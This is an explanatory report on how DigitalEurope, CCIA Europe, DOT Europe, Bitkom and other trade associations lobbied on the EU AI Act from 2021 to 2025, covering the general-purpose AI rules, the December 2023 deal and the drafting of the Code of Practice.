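# Brussels tech trade associations and their lobbying on the EU AI Act

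## Who the associations are and what the AI Act asks of their members

Technology companies lobbied on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, through their own staff in Brussels and through trade associations. Companies or other associations fund these bodies to represent them to lawmakers. DigitalEurope, CCIA Europe, Bitkom and DOT Europe appear repeatedly in the record of that lobbying. Between 2021 and 2026, they took part in disputes over the rules for AI models that can do many different tasks, a voluntary code that spells out those rules, and a proposal to postpone parts of the Act.

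### The Act in outline

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopted a position. The three institutions then settled the text in trilogues, the closed negotiations that produce the final wording of most EU laws. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024.

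Most of the AI Act's rules apply to specific uses of AI. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level. The original text banned eight, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A ninth ban, on "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026.

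The next tier covers high-risk systems, which either serve a listed sensitive purpose, such as sorting job applications or scoring loan applicants, or work as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. Anyone who sells one must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A lower tier requires disclosure, so that people can tell when they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI falls into none of these tiers and is subject to almost no duties.

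The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses a system in its own work. Providers have the heavier duties. A company's role under the Act partly explains what it wants from its association. Google and Microsoft provide large AI models. Siemens and Philips make industrial and medical equipment in which AI can be a safety component, so the high-risk rules can apply to them as providers. A bank such as ING is a deployer if it uses a credit-scoring system bought from another company. All five companies have belonged to at least one of the four associations.

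General-purpose AI (GPAI) models fit the risk levels badly because the same model can write advertising copy or sift job applications. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them, and negotiators added some later. All GPAI providers must document their models, and those whose models are in the upper tier, "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises GPAI models, while national authorities supervise most other AI. Most breaches of the Act carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, the maximum is €35 million or 7%.

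The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms and leaves the engineering detail to harmonised standards. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. DigitalEurope (2025) reports, in a survey of its members' priorities, that it belongs to the committee that drafts the AI standards, attends its plenary sessions and regularly comments. The association therefore lobbies on the law and also has a say in the standards that will determine the cost of complying with it.

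The rules were to start in stages:

| Original date | Rules that start to apply |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers |
| August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas, and most of the rest of the Act |
| August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems that are safety parts of regulated products |

The AI Omnibus, an amendment that the institutions agreed in May 2026, later moved the high-risk dates.

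### DigitalEurope

In February 2026, DigitalEurope reported having 120 companies and 43 national trade associations as members, and representing more than 56,000 businesses through them (DigitalEurope 2026). Its undated page *Who we are* puts the number of companies at 134. Bitkom has been one of the German members, but ZVEI, the association of the electrical and digital industry, holds the German seat on the current board.

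Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, described DigitalEurope as a voice of Big Tech. DigitalEurope disputed this, replying that large technology companies are a small part of its membership, that every corporate member pays the same fee and that each member has one vote. The February 2026 figures come from that reply.

The make-up of its board lends this some support. The board that DigitalEurope (2026) announced in July 2026 has ten seats for companies and ten for national associations. Schneider Electric holds the presidency, and the other companies include SAP, Siemens, Nokia, Ericsson, Philips and Cisco, the only American company. Representatives of Google and Intel were also on the board until a year earlier, when DigitalEurope (2025) thanked them on their departure. A lobbying disclosure filed with the U.S. Senate gives more emphasis to the American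 members, describing DigitalEurope as "representing leading US and EU technology companies".

Equal fees and equal votes stop a rich member from buying a larger formal say, but a company with a large policy staff in Brussels can probably follow more working groups and comment on more drafts than a mid-sized machine maker can. Some of the largest American firms can also take part through the national associations they belong to.

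Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl became director general of DigitalEurope in 2017 (DigitalEurope, 2017) and still held the post in July 2026. She came from the Danish IT industry association, whose board she chaired, and had earlier worked for IBM and Oracle, according to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's speaker biography, *Cecilie Bonefeld-Dahl*. Her access to the Commission predates the Act. A profile from the European Internet Forum, where politicians meet the digital industry, lists her as a member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the Commission before it drafted the law. She has also sat on the Commission's forums on industry and on standardisation, according to the European Commission's *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl*.

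### CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and Bitkom

CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group based in Washington. LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, an archived copy of its entry in the EU's lobby register, describes its members as internet companies, equipment makers, software developers and financial service companies. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta are the members that matter most for the AI Act. Matt Schruers runs the parent association, and Daniel Friedlaender headed the Brussels office during the 2025 campaign to delay the Act. Its usual spokesman on AI has been Boniface de Champris, a senior policy manager who had the title of AI policy lead by March 2026.

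DOT Europe is smaller and has a narrower focus, representing online platforms. It began in 2000 as the European Digital Media Association, or EDiMA, and took its present name in 2020. An old membership list in AALEP's *Biggest Tech Associations Representing Digital Companies* includes Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Airbnb, eBay and the Polish marketplace Allegro. The association had 21 members in April 2026 and collected between €740,001 and €750,000 in membership fees the year before, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *DOT Europe AISBL* (2026), the association's entry in the German parliament's lobby register.

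Three people have led DOT Europe since the Commission proposed the Act. Siada El Ramly was director general when the negotiations began. Constantin Gissler succeeded her, most likely at the start of 2024, because LobbyFacts' *DOT Europe* shows that his European Parliament pass began on 1 February 2024 and her last one expired in July 2023. Gissler had led an office for Bitkom and then worked on EU policy for Amazon, according to his biography on DOT Europe's website.

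By May 2026 Benjamin Brake led the association. According to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, he had been a head of department in the German transport ministry, which was also the digital ministry for most of that time, until June 2025, and had earlier represented IBM in Berlin. In government he had worked on EU digital policy, on which the association lobbies.

Bitkom is a national association and the only one of the four based outside Brussels and Washington. It represents more than 2,200 companies in Germany's digital economy, from start-ups to the German subsidiaries of large American technology companies, and gets most of its funding from their fees. Its members also include companies that mainly use technology, such as the bank ING. An ING manager says on Bitkom's membership page that the working groups let the bank help shape parts of legislation that "often fly under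 the radar".

Bitkom's president is Ralf Wintergerst, whose post is honorary and held by an executive from a member company. Bernhard Rohleder is the full-time chief executive, and Susanne Dehmel sits on the management board and speaks on AI. When the Act entered into force, Wintergerst warned in Bitkom (2024) that long legal uncertainty and bureaucratic procedures would hold back European AI. He also asked the AI Office to work out the requirements for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with industry.

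### Other groups that took part

BusinessEurope speaks for business as a whole and is funded by its members, which are national employers' and industry federations. It has had around 600 high-level meetings with the Commission since 2014, more than any other lobby group, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) by the German campaign group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. AmCham EU, the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union, relies on fees from American companies that do business in Europe. ITI, the Information Technology Industry Council, is a Washington association of large technology companies and has an office in Brussels. BSA, or The Software Alliance, represents makers of business software such as Microsoft, Oracle and SAP.

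Two other groups speak for small companies. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance brings together national and regional associations of small digital firms, and gets its income from membership fees and EU-funded projects. Allied for Startups is a network of start-up associations that also has ties to large companies. Unlike the DIGITAL SME Alliance, it appears in LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20*, a list of the organisations to which 20 large companies declare an affiliation in the EU register.

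### What they declare that they spend

Lobbyists report their spending in the EU Transparency Register, usually as a range. The entries here cover different years, so they are only roughly comparable. DOT Europe declared €700,000 to €799,999 for 2023. LobbyFacts' *ITI* lists ITI's spending as €600,000 to €699,999 for the year to November 2023. CCIA declared €400,000 to €499,999 for 2018, well before the Act, so the figure is a poor guide to its later spending. The broader business groups spend more. In LobbyControl's 2026 figures, BusinessEurope declares at least €6 million and AmCham EU €1.5 million.

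DigitalEurope spends much more on lobbying than the specialist associations. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, reported that it was among the sector's ten biggest spenders, which together declared €49 million. Meta accounted for €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple for €7 million each. Amazon declared about €7 million at the time, judging by LobbyControl's later figures. That leaves about €18 million for the other six, or an average of €3 million each. DigitalEurope's budget is probably close to that average.

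The tech sector spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying, according to the latest total, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from the register in October 2025. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) puts the total at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. LobbyControl's June 2026 figure of €73 million covers only the sector's 23 biggest spenders, so it doesn't show that spending fell.

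It is harder to say how much of the growth is new lobbying. The number of registered digital organisations rose from 565 to 733 between 2023 and 2025, according to Bursa's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, partly because of new transparency rules and partly because AI developers such as OpenAI and Mistral arrived. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* reports that the rules made registration a condition for some kinds of contact with the institutions, and that 4,112 organisations of all kinds joined in 2025. Some of the additional spending therefore probably comes from lobbyists who were already active but had not registered. The combined budget of the ten biggest spenders is a better measure of new lobbying, and it rose from €40 million to €49 million over the same two years.

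The declarations are unreliable because registrants both understate and overstate their budgets. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory argue that companies under-report, and after they complained in 2025, the register's staff found that nine corporate lobbies had done so substantially. But of the €47.7 million in corrections that followed, only €2.45 million were additions. Nearly all the rest came from overstated budgets and entries that disappeared from the register.

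An association's budget is also a weak measure of its attention to the AI Act. DOT Europe's budget covered some two dozen EU files in 2023. LobbyFacts lists 36 meetings between the association and commissioners, their advisers or directors-general up to March 2024. None lists the AI Act as its subject, while copyright and disinformation come up repeatedly. DOT Europe may have lobbied on AI at lower levels, where the Commission did not publish its meetings, or it may have left much of the early work to others.

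### One company, several associations

Large companies usually belong to several of these associations. Google has belonged to DigitalEurope, CCIA, DOT Europe, Bitkom, ITI and AmCham EU, while also lobbying under its own name. Microsoft has been in DigitalEurope, DOT Europe, Bitkom, ITI, AmCham EU and BSA. European companies do the same on a smaller scale. SAP, for example, has a seat on DigitalEurope's board and belongs to Bitkom and BSA. LobbyControl's list of organisations linked to 20 large companies has 236 entries, although it includes think tanks and counts a few organisations twice. Every association introduced here is on the list except the DIGITAL SME Alliance.

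Overlapping membership matters for reading joint letters, a common tool in all three disputes. If DigitalEurope, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, Bitkom, ITI and AmCham EU sign the same letter, it carries six signatures, but Google is a member of all six associations. Bitkom's signature also overlaps with DigitalEurope's, because Bitkom helps to form DigitalEurope's position and then signs again for itself. The businesses "represented" overlap too. A Munich software firm that joins Bitkom can count among both Bitkom's 2,200 companies and DigitalEurope's 56,000, and it may have no opinion on the letter.

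The signatures still provide some information. Each association needs its own members to accept a position, and in DigitalEurope or Bitkom these include manufacturers and banks whose interests differ from Google's. A further signature adds more when the association's members differ more from those of the associations that have already signed. If CCIA Europe has signed, DOT Europe's signature adds little, but the DIGITAL SME Alliance's would add a good deal.

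## The dispute over rules for general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2023

The associations liked the Commission's April 2021 proposal mainly because it regulated AI by use. On the day it came out, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl called it "a good baseline" in DigitalEurope's *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021), though she worried about small software firms that had never dealt with product-safety law. AmCham EU also welcomed the risk-based approach in *EU proposes first-ever legal framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

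The trade associations objected to how the proposal divided responsibilities, with most duties falling on the provider. In August, DigitalEurope (2021) argued that a provider cannot foresee every use of its system or know what data a customer will later feed into it. It wanted companies to be free to divide the duties by contract. A month later, DOT Europe (2021) asked lawmakers to clarify the balance of responsibilities along the supply chain.

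General-purpose AI hardly came up in this first round. Bitkom (2023) noted in a later position paper that one recital of the proposal called on suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that build on them. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Council minutes in which the Commission said it saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated".

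### Who should carry the duties

The member states reopened the matter in November 2021, when general-purpose AI entered the Council's draft. In 2022 the French presidency proposed duties for providers, who would check their own compliance. The Czech presidency then went further, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Under the position that the Council adopted in December 2022, a general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose would have to meet the high-risk requirements, in an adapted form that the Commission would define later. A provider that in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions would be exempt.

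In September 2022, BSA led ten associations in urging the EU institutions to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act. The associations argued that including it would place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI and harm open-source development (BSA 2022). BSA reasoned that people use general-purpose tools mainly for low-risk tasks, so regulating the tools themselves would mostly burden harmless uses. BusinessEurope likewise warned that broad regulation of these systems "defies the logic" of the risk-based approach.

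DigitalEurope was milder. In *The AI Act* (2022), a joint statement with its national members, it asked governments to give "the right responsibilities to the right actor", including for general-purpose AI, and repeated its request for contractual freedom.

Bitkom opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act, but the amendments it proposed in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) would still have given model developers a legal duty to help others comply. It wanted a new legal role, the "AI supplier", for the company that develops a general-purpose system and holds the rights to it. The supplier would have to give the maker of a high-risk product the information it needed to comply, and the two could settle the details by contract. Bitkom also objected that the Council had left the central question of what model makers must do to the Commission's officials.

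### The Parliament's text and the autumn deadlock

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few days before the Council adopted its position, and the Parliament had to react to the new system. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities.

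In June, the Parliament instead wrote separate duties for "foundation models", the term then used for general-purpose models. These duties, in a new Article 28b, applied whatever the model's eventual use. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, providers would have to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and account for this to the authorities. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

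During the trilogues, on 29 September 2023, about fifteen trade associations, including CCIA and BSA, asked negotiators not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems. They also wanted developers to be able to prohibit high-risk uses or limit their own liability for what others did (Agence Europe, *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*, 2023).

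In October the negotiators moved towards tiers, with stricter rules for "very capable" or "high-impact" models, possibly including regular checks by outside experts. Agreement seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October, but the talks broke down on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy refused to accept binding rules of this kind. Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), attributes their position to pressure from two start-ups that developed foundation models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Another meeting on 27 November brought no progress, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

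### Three interventions in November 2023

In *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (23 November 2023), DigitalEurope and 32 national associations supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. They claimed that nobody can measure whether a model is "very capable" or "high-impact", and that these concepts would not last. They also objected to overlaps between the Act and existing product law, especially for medical devices. These overlaps mattered more to DigitalEurope's manufacturers than to its model makers.

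Bitkom's chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, signed that letter, and the association's president, Ralf Wintergerst, issued his own statement the same day. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Wintergerst asked for thoroughness before speed, citing the EU's data protection law, which still caused legal uncertainty after five years. He called the tiers a mistake because they depended on a model's size, which in his view does not measure risk. He endorsed the French, German and Italian proposal.

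Four days later BSA, CCIA, Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco (a German internet industry association) and ITI published a joint letter. They too objected to tiers whose criteria had no clear link to risk. Unlike DigitalEurope, they did not rule out measuring a model's capability, but they asked that any technical test follow the scientific consensus and come after consultation with industry, academics and civil society. They also wanted the Act to formalise information-sharing between a model's provider and its deployers about the model's capabilities and limits, and they did not endorse self-regulation in the letter.

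The six associations rejected any new copyright duties because the Copyright Directive already let rightsholders opt out of text and data mining, and they called the addition "out of place in the AI Act". DigitalEurope did not sign the letter, but its *AI Act trilogues* (2023), a position paper of 16 October, contains the same passage almost word for word. Bitkom (2023) took the same view in a separate paper in November. The six associations and DigitalEurope have many members in common and may have worked from a shared draft, so the agreement on this point is probably less significant than the number of signatures suggests.

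Some of the associations' largest members also disagreed with each other, although the associations presented a united front. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft told governments on 13 October that the Act should focus only on the most capable foundation models. A few days later, Google wanted negotiators to reject the upper tier. Both companies belonged to DOT Europe and ITI, and the November letter was closer to Google's position.

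BusinessEurope and AmCham EU were less specific. While the Parliament was drafting its position, BusinessEurope signed the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* with BSA, ITI and associations of carmakers, insurers and medical technology companies. The signatories asked the Parliament to keep the risk-based approach, allow duties to be allocated by contract and take more time. AmCham EU made its public request after the deal, asking lawmakers in *Balancing the AI Act* (2023) to put innovation first and resolve the remaining issues in technical meetings.

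### Regulating uses or regulating models

The best argument for regulating uses of AI is that the high-risk requirements depend on what a system is for. A company that sells recruitment software must train the software on data suited to the applicants it will sort and design human oversight for hiring decisions. The developer of a general model does not know what its customers will use it for. Microsoft told the Czech presidency in 2022 that nobody could comply with the high-risk requirements without knowing a system's purpose.

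DigitalEurope's October paper made the case most fully. It argued that a customer service chatbot and a medical diagnosis tool need different safeguards even if they run on the same model, and that the company deploying the tool knows which ones. It also argued that most harm depends on decisions that others make after the model leaves its developer. Numeum and Bitkom (2023), the main French and German digital associations, argued more generally in a joint letter that risk arises only in a specific use.

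This argument is strong against the Council's 2022 text, which would have applied requirements written for specific uses to systems that have no specific use. It is weaker against the Parliament's text, which set out duties written for the models themselves.

Some defects exist in a model before anyone uses it. A company that rents access to a model usually cannot see the training data or change the model's parameters. If the model treats one group of applicants worse than another, the company can test for the problem and stop using the model, but only the developer can retrain it. The information sharing the associations offered would warn the customer but not fix the model. Bareis adds that a single flaw can spread into every application built on the model, and that the three governments' plan would shift compliance and liability costs to thousands of smaller organisations.

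Rules for deployers also do little about deliberate misuse, because criminals will not carry out conformity assessments. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that people can use general-purpose AI for phishing and ransomware.

Contractual freedom works well between companies of similar size, such as Siemens and Microsoft, but a ten-person firm will usually have to accept the model provider's standard terms. The provider could then use the contract to pass its duties on to the smaller firm.

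DigitalEurope conceded part of this. In the October paper it called "some level of risk management", data governance and cybersecurity essential for foundation models, as long as the requirements stayed general and covered only what the developer controls. The two sides therefore disagreed about how detailed the developer's duties should be and whether an authority could enforce them, a narrower dispute than the slogans about uses and technologies suggested.

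### Small businesses on both sides

Almost every association invoked small companies, but the groups that represent them disagreed. Allied for Startups signed BSA's letter of September 2022, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance advised its members not to sign. Its secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti, told Schyns that Big Tech had asked some of them to sign. He saw no benefit for small firms, which would bear the compliance duties if model providers did not.

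Allied for Startups counts Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta among its sponsors. It answered that it forms its positions with its member associations, and that the proposed duties would also apply to many European start-ups. The sponsorship is a reason for caution, but Mistral and Aleph Alpha showed a year later that the point about start-ups had some merit. A start-up that develops a model and one that builds a product on someone else's model have opposite interests in this dispute.

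The DIGITAL SME Alliance tried to accommodate both sides. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published just before the December trilogue, it asked for an independent assessment of very large models and relief for smaller developers. It proposed defining "very large" by computing power, the number of end users and the number of business users, following the EU's law on dominant digital platforms. Its president, Oliver Grün, wanted to regulate foundation models only if they dominated the market. This was partly an argument about market power, and such a rule would not cover a dangerous model with few users.

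On 1 December 2023, Stanford CRFM, a research centre that studies foundation models, mapped the debate and placed DigitalEurope and the DIGITAL SME Alliance on opposite sides (Stanford CRFM, 2023). At the time, each association claimed to represent more than 45,000 businesses.

### The December compromise

Negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on Friday 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe. The deal kept the tiers. All providers of GPAI models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models and protect them against attack, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

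The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider can contest this presumption. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier if it falls below the threshold, using other criteria such as its number of users. The DIGITAL SME Alliance thought the threshold probably covered only three companies at the time, all American.

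| Demand | Who made it | Result in the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only transparency rules, or self-regulation, for foundation models | DigitalEurope, Bitkom | Largely met in the lower tier, refused in the upper |
| No tiers based on capability or size | DigitalEurope, Bitkom | Refused |
| Criteria linked to risk and based on scientific consensus | BSA, CCIA, DOT Europe, ITI and others | Partly met: training compute creates a presumption that providers can contest |
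| Information for companies further down the chain | All four main associations | Met, as a legal duty |
| No new copyright duties | DigitalEurope, Bitkom, CCIA, DOT Europe and others | Refused |
| Freedom to allocate duties by contract | DigitalEurope, Bitkom, BusinessEurope | Refused for the model provider's own duties |
| An exemption for open-source foundation models | DigitalEurope | Partly met: relief from documentation duties in the lower tier |
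| At least 48 months to prepare | DigitalEurope | Refused: 12 months for GPAI, 24 or 36 for high-risk systems |
| Thresholds for computing power and users | DIGITAL SME Alliance | Largely met |
| Independent assessment of very large models | DIGITAL SME Alliance | Refused: providers can evaluate their own models |

For most models, the outcome was close to what DigitalEurope had asked for in November, since the lower tier consists almost entirely of documentation and disclosure requirements. The associations lost on the principle that the Act should regulate only uses of AI, and on the rules for the few models that their largest American members were building.

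The FLOP threshold also makes the upper tier measurable, contrary to the claim that nobody could measure it, because developers can estimate how much computation their training runs take. It is a weaker answer to Wintergerst's objection, since training compute is a rough proxy for capability and a rougher one for danger. That is presumably why the Act allows some models below the threshold to be included and some above it to be excluded.

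In public, the associations gave little sign of partial success. Siada El Ramly complained that the approach "runs counter to" the Act's risk-based nature and "fails to consider the specificities of the technology". DOT Europe (2023) dated her statement 7 December, but it begins with the news that negotiators "have just announced" an agreement, which they reached late on 8 December. The session began on 6 December, so DOT Europe probably prepared the text for an earlier finish and forgot to change the date.

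CCIA Europe responded on 9 December with *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), in which Daniel Friedlaender said that "speed seems to have prevailed over quality" and Boniface de Champris warned that the Act might chase away Europe's own AI champions. CCIA did welcome the chance for developers to show that a system in a listed area does not pose a high risk. Bonefeld-Dahl argued in DigitalEurope's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) that the rules for foundation models had turned the risk-based approach "on its head". Rohleder of Bitkom (2023) called the deal a political showcase at the expense of the economy and society. Markus Beyrer of BusinessEurope (2023) was less hostile, calling the deal a positive but rushed step and asking for guidelines to make the law clearer.

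The DIGITAL SME Alliance was the exception, and found many of its requests in the text. The other associations had a reason to sound dissatisfied whatever they had won, because weeks of technical drafting remained. CCIA, DOT Europe and DigitalEurope all used their statements to ask for changes during that drafting.

### What the meeting records show

Industry had far more contact with lawmakers than its critics did. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) recorded in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. That was 67%, up from 56% in the years before. Of senior Commission officials' 97 meetings on AI, 84 (87%) were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

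For the Parliament, the group used records that Parltrack, a parliamentary data project, had gathered from the institution's website on 12 October 2023, so the count misses the last months of the trilogues. The group counted meetings whose title or related file mentioned artificial intelligence, then used public information to sort the lobbyists by type. A meeting listed under "digital policy" would not appear even if AI was the main subject.

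The underlying records are incomplete too. Only the MEPs responsible for a file had to report their meetings. Their assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not. The 2023 totals also don't separate companies from associations. Schyns separated them for the earlier period and found that, by mid-January 2023, companies accounted for 39% of 1,012 recorded meetings and trade associations for 17%. DOT Europe had nine, placing it among the ten most frequent visitors. It had evidently lobbied the Parliament on the Act, although no record of its meetings at the top of the Commission mentions the Act. AmCham EU had seven meetings with MEPs in March 2023 alone, when the Parliament was debating its first proposals on general-purpose AI.

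These figures measure access. Industry's high share is partly to be expected, since the Act applies mainly to companies. Corporate Europe Observatory links the lobbying in March to the Parliament's decision not to treat all general-purpose AI as high-risk. The timing is consistent with this, but the proposal also had opponents inside the Parliament, and the records do not show which members changed their minds after a meeting.

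Its forecasts were too pessimistic, too. In February 2023 it expected lawmakers to postpone the question of general-purpose AI, and in November it said the Act had "no teeth left", but the December deal contained binding duties for every provider of general-purpose AI.

The evidence is thinnest for the Council, where the resistance of November 2023 came from. Council diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained some papers through the Swedish government, but those it describes come mostly from Google, Microsoft and Meta. They detail what the companies wanted, including a 134-page table of amendments from Meta, but contain very little about how DigitalEurope or Bitkom dealt with the governments whose proposal they endorsed.

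## The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2025

The December 2023 compromise imposed a short list of duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The Act left the details of how to comply to a Code of Practice, which gave the associations a second chance to argue over the same duties.

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code. They chaired four working groups and took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including model providers, small firms, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Work began in September 2024. The experts published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March (Wolters Kluwer, *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), and the final text on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

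The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter explains what a copyright policy should contain. Both are meant for all GPAI providers. The Safety and Security chapter is the most demanding, but it concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. It accounted for 16 of the 18 commitments in the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

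Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission says involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find its own way to show that it meets them.

### What the associations said about each draft

CCIA Europe criticized the second draft on the day it appeared. Its *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) complained that participants had only ten days to comment on the first draft, and that it was unclear how the experts had dealt with hundreds of replies in two weeks. It also objected that the second draft revived ideas lawmakers had rejected, such as mandatory third-party assessment. The association's spokesman, Boniface de Champris, said the draft would endanger trade secrets and put developers' willingness to sign "seriously at risk".

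The European Writers' Council, which wanted much stricter copyright rules, shared industry's complaint about haste and told the Commission privately that the procedure was rushed and "highly inappropriate".

The third draft was shorter and less strict, and the associations' tone changed a little. *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that De Champris saw "limited progress" but still objected to the copyright and transparency measures and to "burdensome external risk assessments". Elias Papadopoulos, DOT Europe's policy director, said the draft "has been somewhat improved", but he also criticised external assessment, which he said the Act does not require.

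On 1 April 2025, Bitkom and 14 other national associations (2025), in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and complained of heavy reporting obligations. They also wanted more certainty for companies that fine-tune or modify someone else's model. Bitkom has more of these downstream companies among its members than CCIA does. The letter gave few details, but eight associations from Central and Eastern Europe, three of which had signed it, set out eleven specific objections in a longer paper.

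In May, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, BSA, ITI and six other groups published their own statement, *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025). They called parts of the draft "unnecessarily complex, burdensome, and beyond the scope of the AI Act". Only two groups, Allied for Startups and the Italian association Anitec-Assinform, signed both texts. Google belonged to associations on both lists, although the small overlap makes the statements look like independent support for the same position.

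DigitalEurope signed neither text and said little about the Code. Its main paper on the Act that spring, *Digital simplification package* (2025), has more than a dozen headings, none about the Code. It did ask for changes to the underlying rules, so that models already on the market would stay exempt from most GPAI duties unless their developers changed them significantly, and authorities would lose the right to inspect source code. Article 92 gives the Commission that right when it evaluates a GPAI model. DigitalEurope argued that companies might otherwise withdraw older models that customers still relied on, and that authorities could not keep source code safe.

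Most of the paper dealt with high-risk systems and standards, which matter more to the manufacturers on DigitalEurope's board. DigitalEurope's members that make models could leave lobbying on the Code to CCIA or ITI. DOT Europe was not much more active. Its only visible contributions were Papadopoulos's comments and its signature in May.

The associations disagreed more openly about the final text. CCIA Europe called it a "disproportionate burden" that left signatories worse off than companies that did not sign. BSA (2025) welcomed better protection of trade secrets and a closer fit with the Act, but still had some concerns. ITI took no clear position and said companies would have to decide whether the Code was workable.

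### Did the Code go beyond the Act?

The associations' central claim was that the Code created new obligations. The Code states that it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones", as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, but this statement of intent proves little. The Act is a better test. Article 56 directed the drafters to describe the types of systemic risk and the measures for assessing and managing them, so the Code had to contain details that the Act lacks. A measure adds an obligation only if it cannot reasonably be derived from Articles 53 and 55, which set out the providers' duties.

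The May statement objected to "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments". The associations had a good case, because Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but does not require outsiders to do this. A recital allows either internal or independent external testing. In October 2023, negotiators considered regular checks by outside experts but left these out of the Act.

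The third draft nevertheless asked for external assessment both before and after a model's release. The final text kept external evaluation as the default, with exceptions such as when a provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. De Champris still considered this disproportionate. The best defence of the measure is that Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and a developer that evaluates its own model has an interest in the result. That is a good reason to want external evaluation, but requiring it stretches the article's wording.

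The third draft required signatories to examine four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Central and Eastern European associations argued that developers could not assess manipulation at the model level, and that loss of control "is generally considered a theoretical risk". The final text kept all four risks.

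The claim of overreach is weak on this point because the Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and one of its recitals mentions problems of control. Critics who said the Code fell short had more reason to complain. In the third draft, the experts moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory list to an optional one. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected that the most serious risks to fundamental rights would remain optional. The final text requires providers to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks beyond the four.

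In a paper for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope called the Code's copyright chapter "make or break". Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting the opt-outs of rightsholders who do not want their work used for training (Morgan Lewis, 2025).

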